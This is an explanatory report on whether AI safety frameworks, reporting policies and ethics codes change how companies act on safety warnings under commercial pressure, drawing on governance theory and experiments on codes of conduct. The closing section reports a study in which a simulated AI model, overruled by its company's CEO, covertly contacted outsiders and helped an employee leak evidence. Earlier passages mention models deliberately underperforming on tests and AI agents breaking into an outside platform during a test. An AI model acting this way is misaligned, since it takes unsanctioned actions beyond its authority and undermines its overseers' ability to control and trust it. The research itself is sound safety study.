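# Do ethics policies and compliance documents change how AI companies handle safety warnings under commercial pressure?

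## How a safety concern travels inside an AI company

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish documents about what they will do when a system looks dangerous. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both set out levels of risk at which they plan extra safeguards, along with rules on how staff may report a problem. Much of this is voluntary. When an employee warns of a danger and acting on the warning would cost the company money or cause delays, it is unclear whether the documents affect the decision. Executives might heed the warning even without the documents, or launch the system despite them.

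Escalation means passing a safety concern to someone with more authority to act on it, and it also covers that person's response. The response matters because a warning can reach the chief executive and still lead to no action.

### Four kinds of document

Ethics principles state values in general terms. A famous example is Google's motto, "Don't be evil". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions it alongside a weightier example, Anthropic's stated public purpose of "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must legally balance that purpose against its shareholders' interests. An engineer could not tell from either statement whether to release a particular model.

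A safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. It sets thresholds, which are written levels of risk or capability at which the policy calls for a given action. For instance, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

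Speak-up policies set out how staff may report concerns and how the company protects them when they do. One example is the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January. Content rules cover how the model should behave. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values on October 29, 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A model that departs from its content rules is therefore a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and does not necessarily mean that anyone at the company has broken a rule.

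Some companies go beyond publishing such texts and build a compliance programme around them, which combines the policy with training, reporting channels, investigations and sanctions.

### A finding one week before launch

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds, a week before a model's release, that she can get it to help with a step in making a biological weapon by rewording her requests. According to the launch file, the model's safeguards block that kind of help. Written rules could change each stage of how the company handles her finding.

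A tester first has to notice the problem, and she could easily miss it. What testers find depends on which tests the company runs, how hard they push and how many days they get. A policy document can set all of these in advance, but it can set them badly. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, includes an October 2024 account of its first year under a safety framework. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for eliciting the most a model can do, such as taking the best of many answers. The first version of the framework had also required testing every three months. Anthropic concluded that this pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it changed the interval to six months.

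Noticing a safety problem also means recognising that a finding matters. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. "Significantly" is not a numerical cutoff, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A single transcript might be the first sign of a serious failure or a fluke, and people with a launch to protect can argue in good faith that it is a fluke.

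Next she has to report it, most naturally to her manager, who may be responsible for the launch date. A document could give her other people to go to, let her stay anonymous, and forbid retaliation, such as dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming her for raising the concern. Anthropic's policy does all three. Staff can take concerns to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

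Anthropic set up this channel for "potential noncompliance" with the policy, but the tester's finding is about a model, and she has not found any noncompliance. It would become a compliance matter only if someone pressed on with the launch in breach of a commitment. Until then, she mostly depends on the ordinary chain of command. Anthropic's March 2026 update added a route for informal questions about possible violations, which may help someone in her position who is unsure whether her concern is a compliance matter.

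The tester's concern then passes through several people, each of whom summarises it, before it reaches those who can stop a launch. "I got weapons help out of it in an afternoon" can become "one open item from testing" on a slide. A document could name the recipient, set a deadline and require the original evidence to be attached to the summary.

Most of the timelines in Anthropic's policy are too slow for a problem that must be dealt with in a week. The company publishes its Risk Reports, general assessments of the danger from its models, every three to six months. The board hears about reports of noncompliance every quarter. Outside reviewers, where there are any, get 30 days to comment. Two provisions are quicker. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, though someone has to substantiate the report first. It also promises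 a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and the tester's finding would clearly belong in that analysis.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

Someone then has to decide whether to launch on schedule or wait. A document can settle who makes that decision and who has to prove their case. The same evidence may lead to a launch if the person raising the concern must show that the model is dangerous, but to a delay if the company must show that it is safe. OpenAI's rule for High models requires the company to show safety before launch.

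The Preparedness Framework in force appears to be the version OpenAI announced on April 15, 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2026, the company published a companion Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. No replacement seems to have appeared by late November.

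Under the 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted when the framework came out. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. The company's most recent description, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of November 18, 2026, keeps this arrangement and places safety reviews at each stage of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release. So the tester could persuade every member of the advisory group, and the leadership could still decide to release the model. She would then need the board committee to take up her concern within days.

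The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to be 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public purpose, learn of these decisions afterwards.

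The order changes when the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk". This is the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The requirement makes it harder to use rivals' models as an excuse, but it also gives an executive in a hurry a reason to argue that the model is safe in absolute terms, which requires fewer approvals.

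The Responsible Scaling Officer receives complaints about breaches, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and approves releases together with the chief executive. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two. On paper, the officer may have something close to a veto over launches, but the officer also works at a company the chief executive runs.

The policy gives the Trust some powers that fall short of overruling the pair. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. People dispute how much independent power the Trust has. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

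The last step is choosing a remedy. Even if the company decides in the tester's favour, the result could be a month's delay, a better filter by Wednesday night, a release to vetted customers only, or a sentence in the published test results. A document can specify the remedy before anyone knows which launch it will affect. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic removed that general commitment when it rewrote the framework in February 2026.

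Under the July 2026 text, the tester could still cite Anthropic's commitment to keep its safeguards against this kind of weapons help at least as strong as those it already has. These include classifiers, which are automated filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. If she has found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic may not be meeting that commitment, but the text does not commit it to a delay if that happens. Anthropic's explicit commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in November on the basis of expected future models. The commitments to delay also depend on how far along and how careful Anthropic's competitors are. In all other cases, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider"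 pausing.

### What a week costs

A company is under commercial pressure when acting on a safety concern would reduce its revenue or funding, delay a launch, or weaken its competitive position. Deadlines and budgets are enough to create this pressure, even if nobody orders anyone to keep quiet.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is in place, which it expects in December. That single contract will require roughly $700 million a week, whether or not a new model goes on sale. Anthropic's customers pay largely by use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* relays the company's warning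 that slower growth could strain its cash position. A week's delay to one model would cost far less than a week's revenue, since customers would go on using the existing ones, but it would still affect people who are watching those numbers.

Competition adds to the commercial pressure. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, but thezvi considered this disappointing by the company's standards. The causes he listed included customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September. In a post reported in Omni's *Anthropic senarelägger släpp*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay significant because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

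Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. *AISN #86*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worried that a listed company would face more pressure to keep its lead. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models, treating as a risk what a safety tester would consider a good outcome.

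Safeguards cost money even when they don't delay a launch. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 uses about 20% extra computing power. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

A company can have financial reasons to heed a safety warning as well as to ignore it. Anthropic also told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, and a weapons scandal in the month of a stock-market listing would be expensive. But a delay almost certainly costs money this quarter, whereas any losses from ignoring the tester are uncertain and may not come until after the chief executive has left, if they come at all.

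### What to ask of a case

Public accounts of real cases are incomplete and usually lack meeting minutes. Readers can compare cases by asking whether a written rule covered the concern, whether anyone invoked it, who decided, and what changed as a result.

The frameworks do not cover all dangers equally. The tester's finding concerns biological weapons, which both companies' frameworks cover. If she had found that a model was good at mass political manipulation, she would have had less in OpenAI's framework to cite. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated that danger as a critical risk. A finding that the model deliberately underperformed on tests would have fallen into what OpenAI calls a research category. The Decoder explained that the company was still developing its threat models and tests for that category.

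The hardest thing to learn is usually whether anyone invoked the rule. An email that cites a threshold is good evidence that people discussed the document, but the absence of one proves little, since a rule can also shape a decision through a test it caused someone to schedule six months earlier. It also matters who decides, because a rule works differently when the person applying it is also responsible for the launch date. The last question has to be whether the product or the schedule changed, because companies hold meetings, thank people for their input and open reviews, and then ship the same model on the same day.

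Even full answers would not show whether the policy changed the decision. If a launch slips by ten days, the framework may have caused the delay, but the transcript may also have frightened the chief executive or the lawyers, or the data centre may not have been ready. Nobody can observe what would have happened at the same company in the same week without the document. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, clarifies that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances it sees fit, whether or not the policy calls for it, so a pause is weak evidence that the policy compelled anything. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions will not resolve this either, because it is designed to check whether the company followed its procedures and does not assess outcomes.

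The missing comparison can also make a policy seem less effective than it is. A company that ships a model over a tester's objection might, without any framework, have shipped it a month earlier with no filter. Anthropic describes public goals as a "forcing function" that gets difficult safety work done ahead of time, and counts this among its own policy's past successes. If that is right, the policy prevents some confrontations, an effect that a study of confrontations will miss. However, this is the company's assessment of itself, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

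A second problem is that overruled warnings are more likely to become public than heeded ones. A tester whom executives overrule may resign, talk to a reporter or file a complaint, while one they heed is bound by confidentiality and has no grievance to air. Suppose a hypothetical company receives 100 serious warnings, heeds 80 and overrules 20. If half of the overruled warnings and one in twenty of the heeded ones become public, outsiders see ten overruled warnings and four heeded ones. They conclude that the company overrules about 70% of warnings, when it actually overrules 20%.

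Companies skew the record the other way by announcing delays that make them look careful and choosing which failures to admit. In its account of its first year, Anthropic disclosed lapses including a round of evaluations that finished three days late, and judged that every lapse had posed minimal risk. Such disclosures are better than silence, but the company chose which lapses to report and rated their severity itself. In its policy, Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly of more serious matters, but says only that it "may" tell the public. Some warnings leave no trace because a tester facing a deadline decides that the result was probably a fluke.

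## Why a written policy might or might not bind a company

### The author of a rule can rewrite it

Safety frameworks face what economists call the commitment problem, because a company that publishes one usually keeps the power to amend it. At first the promise requires almost nothing of the company, and it may win over customers, regulators and job applicants. Keeping it becomes harder later, for instance when a tester finds a way around the safeguards, and the company may then lose less by changing the rule than by delaying the launch.

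*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as something an actor could not go back on, or could go back on only with serious consequences for itself. By that definition, a framework that a company can amend without consequence is not a commitment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that even a company that wants to develop AI safely "cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards" without outside enforcement, meaning checks and penalties from a regulator, court or independent auditor.

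A written policy can probably constrain a company even without a regulator, because staff may resign or customers may leave if the company weakens it. Companies also have good reasons to keep the power to amend their policies, because first drafts contain mistakes. Anthropic's original three-month testing interval, which it later relaxed, may have been one. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is hard to tell a correction from a retreat when a company gives no reasons for the change.

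### Policies kept apart from the work

Decoupling is the separation of a formal policy from the daily decisions it is supposed to govern. A company has no need to rewrite a policy that never affected its launches. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that schools, hospitals and firms adopt offices and procedures that do little for the work itself because they need legitimacy as well as efficiency. Organisations attract money and trust by having the structures that outsiders consider proper, but following those structures to the letter would get in the way of the work, so they keep the structures separate from the work.

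Meyer and Rowan listed some signs of this: goals become vague, inspections turn into ceremonies, and data on results disappear. They wrote that hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. An AI company might similarly count the safety reviews it holds but keep no record of how many changed a product.

A company's policy can become decoupled from its practice without anyone lying. A tester assumes that the advisory group reads her evidence, the group assumes that executives weigh its advice, and the public assumes that somebody is checking. Meyer and Rowan expected such trust to replace inspection mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. Very few people can check a claim that an AI model is safe, so decoupling seems likely in AI safety work.

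*Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) used surveys and archives to test part of the theory on corporate ethics programmes. The results generally supported the idea that outside pressure encourages programmes that are easy to keep separate from the company's everyday work. Top managers' commitment could encourage both these programmes and ones built into that work, so it doesn't guarantee that a programme will be built in. In a companion study, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), a programme's scope depended more on outside factors, while the way it tried to control behaviour depended more on managers' commitment. A new law might therefore lead an AI company to write a longer framework without changing how its executives use it.

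The law can make it profitable for a company to adopt a policy without following it. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, points out that American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Courts can easily see whether a company has a code, a training course and a complaints procedure, but they have trouble telling whether these prevent misconduct. A company can therefore adopt these visible features, reduce its legal risk and carry on as before, which Krawiec calls cosmetic compliance. The misconduct may be profitable because penalties are low or detection is unlikely, or it may continue because managers collect the gains while the company bears most of the losses.

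One of Krawiec's examples closely resembles the tester's position. In a harassment case from 2000, an employee of the supermarket chain Publix had complained informally to three managers. The court held that the company did not legally know about the harassment because its policy named other channels for complaints. A reporting policy can thus protect a company legally even when its managers have received a warning. The ruling would not automatically apply to an AI safety warning, but it shows why the choice of channel matters.

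Krawiec wrote that most managers no doubt want to prevent violations, and that honest companies also end up paying for elaborate programmes in case something goes wrong.

### How exceptions become the standard

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at the contractor that built its booster rockets had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals (O-rings). It was 36°F at liftoff. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, 2025), the sociologist Diane Vaughan said the disaster had first looked to her like a typical case of misconduct, with managers ignoring the danger to keep to a schedule.

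In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) explains that she changed her mind after the archives showed that the managers had followed NASA's rules. For years, the boosters had come back damaged from some flights. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a heightened risk, analysed it, found a local cause and reclassified it as acceptable. They then judged the next case of damage against what they had already accepted. Each tolerated exception became part of the new standard, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

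An AI company could come to accept a high failure rate through a series of small increases. Suppose that a model's safeguards fail on one in 1,000 reworded requests, and the team accepts this because the answers that get through are not very useful. The next model fails on one in 500, which seems like a small change. After four more doublings, the rate is about one in 30, though nobody approved the increase as a whole.

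NASA's procedures made the problem worse in some ways. Vaughan found that following every rule reassured the engineers that their risk assessments were correct. *System Effects*, her later chapter on the Challenger and Columbia accidents, describes how a formal four-tier launch review approved the drift because senior reviewers relied on the project teams for their information. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is from the people overseeing it. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests.

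However, managers still overruled a warning when they made the final decision to launch. The years of accepted damage help explain why the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA that the launch was unsafe, but managers could have asked for proof that it was safe.

### How a document could bind

A manager can answer a tester's worry about a model with a different opinion. If the tester says her finding meets a published threshold, a manager who disagrees has to explain why it doesn't. Citing a rule also takes less courage than accusing a boss of recklessness.

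A threshold can also define in advance what counts as serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such rules as "if-then commitments". They are the most direct defence against normalisation, because the team has to compare a finding with a fixed standard rather than with whatever it accepted last time. A numerical threshold works much better than one that relies on a word like "significantly", because the word's meaning can change over time.

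Publishing a policy lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, if they can find out about the conduct. Customers or investors may also be able to sue over a broken promise, but that risk gives the company's lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes new duties in the European Union and California that apply to the text of safety frameworks. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement makes changes harder to hide but does not prevent them.

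### The company's sum

Suppose the company decides what to do about the tester's finding purely in its own interest. It holds the launch only if:

**pL + qS + R > C**

Here p is the chance that the concern is right, and L is what the company itself would lose if it is, for example in lawsuits. If launching would breach the policy, q is the chance that someone detects the breach, and S is the sanction. R is the loss of staff and reputation from launching despite the warning, and C is the cost of the delay.

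The numbers that follow are invented. The decision-makers think there is a 2% chance that the concern is right. If it is, the company would lose $1 billion, so the expected loss, pL, is $20 million. A delay would cost $60 million.

| Situation (amounts in $ millions) | pL | qS | R | Total | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | Launch |
| Policy without a sanction | 20 | 0 | 25 | 45 | 60 | Launch |
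| Same policy, but deciders put p at 4% | 40 | 0 | 25 | 65 | 60 | Hold |
| Policy with a 25% chance of a $100 million penalty, p at 2% | 20 | 25 | 25 | 70 | 60 | Hold |

In the second row, the policy raises R because staff and reporters can now point to a broken promise, but the company still launches. If either the chance of detection (q) or the sanction (S) is near zero, the policy can work only through R, which would have to exceed $40 million here, or by changing the deciders' estimate of p. In the third row, tests required by the policy persuade the deciders that the danger is twice as likely as they thought, and they hold the launch. The sanction in the fourth row would have to come from a statute or a court. If a rival's imminent release raised the cost of delay to $120 million, the company would launch in all four cases.

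The company could also avoid the outcome in the fourth row by rewriting the policy before the launch. The launch would then not breach the policy, so there would be no expected penalty and R would fall back to $10 million. Even if the rewrite cost $15 million in bad publicity, the total would be only $45 million, and the company would launch.

This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company. Suppose that, if the concern is right, they suffer $50 billion of harm that the company never has to pay for. At a 2% chance, the expected harm is $1 billion, nearly 17 times the cost of the delay. That harm affects the decision only if the directors care about those people and look beyond the company's own costs.

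### Where the sum goes wrong

Companies sometimes do reason this way. Vaughan, who calls this the "amoral calculator" model, cites documents in which Ford executives compared the cost of redesigning its Pinto car with a price put on the lives that would be lost without the redesign. But she also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Companies may calculate more often than public bodies because they have profits to protect, but the review is a reason to doubt that calculation is the norm.

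According to the research Vaughan reviews, people in organisations follow rules more than they weigh costs and benefits, and they work with deadlines and partial information. Policies could therefore influence staff more than a cost-benefit calculation implies. Even with no penalty for skipping a required test, staff may run it because it is on the checklist, and it may reveal a problem that stops a launch.

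The calculation also differs between people in the same company. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch may bear little of L, as Krawiec's point about managers implies, while a safety officer who signs the approval may fear for her own reputation. The value of p is also a guess, often made by people who want to launch. After several releases without visible harm, a team might lower p from 2% to 0.5% without learning anything new about the current model. Normalisation of deviance would enter the calculation this way, in this case cutting pL from $20 million to $5 million.

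### What would tell the theories apart

If a company launches a product despite a tester's objection, any of the theories of why a written policy wouldn't influence the company could explain it. Researchers would need records of more than one launch to tell these theories apart.

If the commitment problem is the main obstacle, companies can be expected to follow their rules while they are easy to follow and amend them shortly before a launch that would have broken them, so the dates of amendments matter. Under decoupling, companies would have less need to time amendments this way. They would have similar frameworks but quite different practices, with few records of whether safety reviews changed anything. Under cosmetic compliance, companies would adopt the features that courts reward, and would rarely give safety staff a veto unless courts rewarded that too. Under normalisation, companies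 might never breach their rules, but their launch files would show the accepted failure rate rising over time, with a sensible explanation for each increase.

Zhu partly tests the two explanations by tracing 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' frameworks. If structural secrecy were the explanation, companies would overlook some changes when announcing a revision, but they would be no more likely to omit unflattering changes than others. Under decoupling, they would omit unflattering changes more often. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. This favours decoupling, though language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. Changes in a framework's wording also may not match changes in what the company does.

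A company would provide strong evidence that its policy binds by delaying a profitable launch because of a written threshold, when its executives privately thought the risk was small and neither outsiders nor most staff would have noticed a breach. Researchers could also check whether companies delay launches over dangers their frameworks cover but go ahead despite equally serious ones they omit. If so, the policy may be part of the reason, although companies may also have chosen to cover the dangers that already worried them most.

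## Experiments on whether reading a policy changes a decision

Real launches offer no comparison between people who read a policy and people who didn't, but researchers can create one by giving the policy to a random half of a group and asking everyone to make the same decision. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with an AI company's safety framework, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of a professional code for software developers and a corporate code of conduct.

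### Developers and a professional code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers, mostly over 40, with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

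Participants then read 11 short vignettes, each describing a dilemma, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The dilemmas involved issues such as collecting user data, being honest with a customer and the responsibility to report a problem. The researchers drew many of them from questions that developers had posted online.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any vignette. The results were the same when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. Murphy-Hill said in the university's announcement that the team was "unable to find any effect of the code of ethics on developer decision making" (NC State, 2018).

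One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cut pollution only when it detected an official test. Judging by the answer counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%).

However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56 people and a dilemma that divides them evenly, the code would have to shift answers by about 27 percentage points for a standard test to detect the effect 80% of the time. On the vignette about the responsibility to report, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first answer, compared with 59% of those who didn't. Among students, the figures were 79% and 68%. These gaps of about 12 points may well be chance, especially as this is one of 11 vignettes, but a real effect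 of that size would matter to a company that receives dozens of warnings. The paper's table labels the answers only A and B, so it doesn't show whether people who saw the code leaned towards reporting.

The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to a general statement of good intentions. Its results are more relevant to documents like Google's old motto than to a safety framework with specific thresholds.

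Knowledge of a real scandal was more strongly associated with the students' answers than the code was. After the vignettes, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the case were significantly more willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of past failures might influence developers where a code does not. But they did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow news about corporate scandals may already be more cautious.

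### Managers and the wording of a code

A larger experiment found that a code did change answers. In early 2015, researchers invited 4,659 managers at a European multinational to take part, and 1,005 responded. The researchers assigned 95 respondents to a group with no code. The others read one of ten versions of a one-page code for a fictional company and did a short training exercise on it. All versions contained the same rules, but each had one feature added or changed, such as pictures, examples, stricter wording or a whistleblowing channel.

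The managers then rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they were to take the actions described in a set of vignettes. Four vignettes were about their own conduct, such as charging the company for a spouse's dinner or warning a friend to sell shares before bad results came out. Two were about reporting someone else, either a colleague who had given a company phone to a relative and claimed to have lost it or a line manager who demanded a kickback from a supplier. The researchers added up the ratings in each group.

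| What the managers read | Intention to misbehave (4 to 24) | Intention to report (2 to 12) |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.61 | 9.19 |
| Any of the ten codes | 6.57 | 9.76 |
| Code with strict limits, unsigned | 6.05 | 9.43 |
| Code with pictures of good conduct | 6.15 | 9.96 |
| Code with examples of bad conduct | 6.94 | 9.73 |
| Code with an internal whistleblowing channel | 6.50 | 9.82 |
| Code with an external whistleblowing channel | 6.45 | 10.21 |

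Reading any code lowered managers' intention to misbehave by about one point and raised their intention to report by a little over half a point. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Reading a code explained less than 1% of the variation in either score.

The researchers concluded that the design of a code matters more than its existence. After adjusting for the managers' backgrounds, they found that four of the ten versions clearly reduced the intention to misbehave compared with having no code. These were the one with strict limits and no signature, the one with pictures of good conduct, the one with a foreword about company values, and the one with an internal whistleblowing channel. Neither examples nor a foreword that emphasised sanctions had a clear effect.

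This conclusion goes further than the results allow. Two versions can work equally well even if one clearly beats the no-code group and the other just misses doing so. The versions have to be compared with each other, and the published averages and spreads show that they differed about as much as ten random groups would. (The F-ratio, which compares differences between groups with differences within them, is about 0.97, and chance alone gives about 1.) The experiment is decent evidence that reading a code shortly before a decision changes what managers say they would do, but weak evidence that pictures or strict wording make a code better.

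The whistleblowing channels are the closest match to a speak-up policy. Managers who read about an external channel run by an independent lawyer had the highest intention to report. They scored about half a point higher than managers whose codes mentioned no channel, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for background. Mentioning an internal channel made even less difference. Managers who had attended specific compliance training at their real employer were also more willing to report, but the researchers could not assign that training at random.

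In these vignettes, the colleague with the phone and the manager taking kickbacks are both cheating the company, so a report helps it. A tester who reports a dangerous model a week before launch is instead asking the company to give up money. A code could therefore make staff more willing to report colleagues who cheat the company without making them more willing to delay a product.

### Whether a moral reminder is enough

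A code might influence people by reminding them of their own standards, whatever the code says. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, argued that people cheat for gain only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If a reminder of morality makes that self-deception harder, as this theory predicts, a poster could give a company much of the benefit of an ethics policy.

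Their best-known test had 229 participants. Some wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read at school. They then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to exactly 10. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Half of the participants kept their worksheets, so they could exaggerate without anyone finding out. Among them, those who had recalled books claimed 4.22 grids on average and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. When the experimenters could check the worksheets, the averages were 3.06 and 3.12 respectively, so the reminder appeared to have eliminated cheating.

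In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated this test with materials and advice from the original researchers. Twenty-five laboratories contributed usable data from 5,786 students, and the main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 of them. Students who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, excludes the original reduction of 1.45. No laboratory found a clear reduction.

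The replication is stronger evidence against the Commandments result than against the theory behind it. A reminder can only reduce cheating if people are cheating, and the students may have cheated very little. Among students who recalled books, those who could exaggerate claimed 0.15 grids more than those who could not, a difference small enough to be chance. When Verschuere and colleagues instead used answers that the experimenters had verified for the students who could not cheat, the gap was 0.56 grids. Among students who recalled the Commandments, it was 0.83. They warned that this measure might partly reflect students who had solved a grid but failed to circle the numbers.

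The replication did not retest the honour pledge that Mazar and colleagues had also used. A pledge is closer to corporate practice, since many companies ask staff to confirm that they have read the code of conduct.

The researchers who ran the experiment with managers rejected the theory that their code worked as a reminder, because some versions of it worked and others didn't. But if the versions were about equally effective, the results are what a reminder would produce. The experiment can't show whether the managers responded to the rules, to the reminder, or to a sense that the researchers wanted ethical answers.

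### Pressure from a goal that is almost met

Other experiments vary the pressure without including a policy. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004), participants reported their own performance on a laboratory task. People who missed a specific goal were more likely to cheat than people simply asked to do their best. This happened whether or not reaching the goal earned them money, and the effect was especially strong among those who fell just short.

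A launch team with one unresolved issue from testing has also fallen just short of its goal. If the result carries over, the temptation to explain away a finding would be strongest in the last week before launch, and removing launch bonuses would not eliminate it. The analogy is loose because the participants knew their true scores and misreported them, whereas a product manager who dismisses a tester's transcript may sincerely believe that it is a fluke.

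### An AI model that kept objecting

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that included both a safety warning and a refusal from leadership, but the subject was an AI model. Their paper, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, presents four kinds of failure in AI models acting on their own in high-stakes settings. Some of the work took place under an Anthropic fellowship programme, and two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

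The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes the scenario. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, in a fictional version of Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as intended. Atlas had access to staff messages, calendars and research files. Its instructions were to be helpful and honest, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The scenario led Atlas to conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a Claude model the company was about to release.

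Atlas raised the problem with the team and then emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas told him, "I respect that the call is yours to make", but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to take the matter outside the company and helped her leak it.

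In its post, Anthropic called the conduct in the study "clear misaligned behaviour". Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it was hard to say who would be accountable for the leak, because nobody had instructed the model to make it and much of what motivated Jenny came from the model. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. He also thought Anthropic had an incentive to portray AI models as dangerous.

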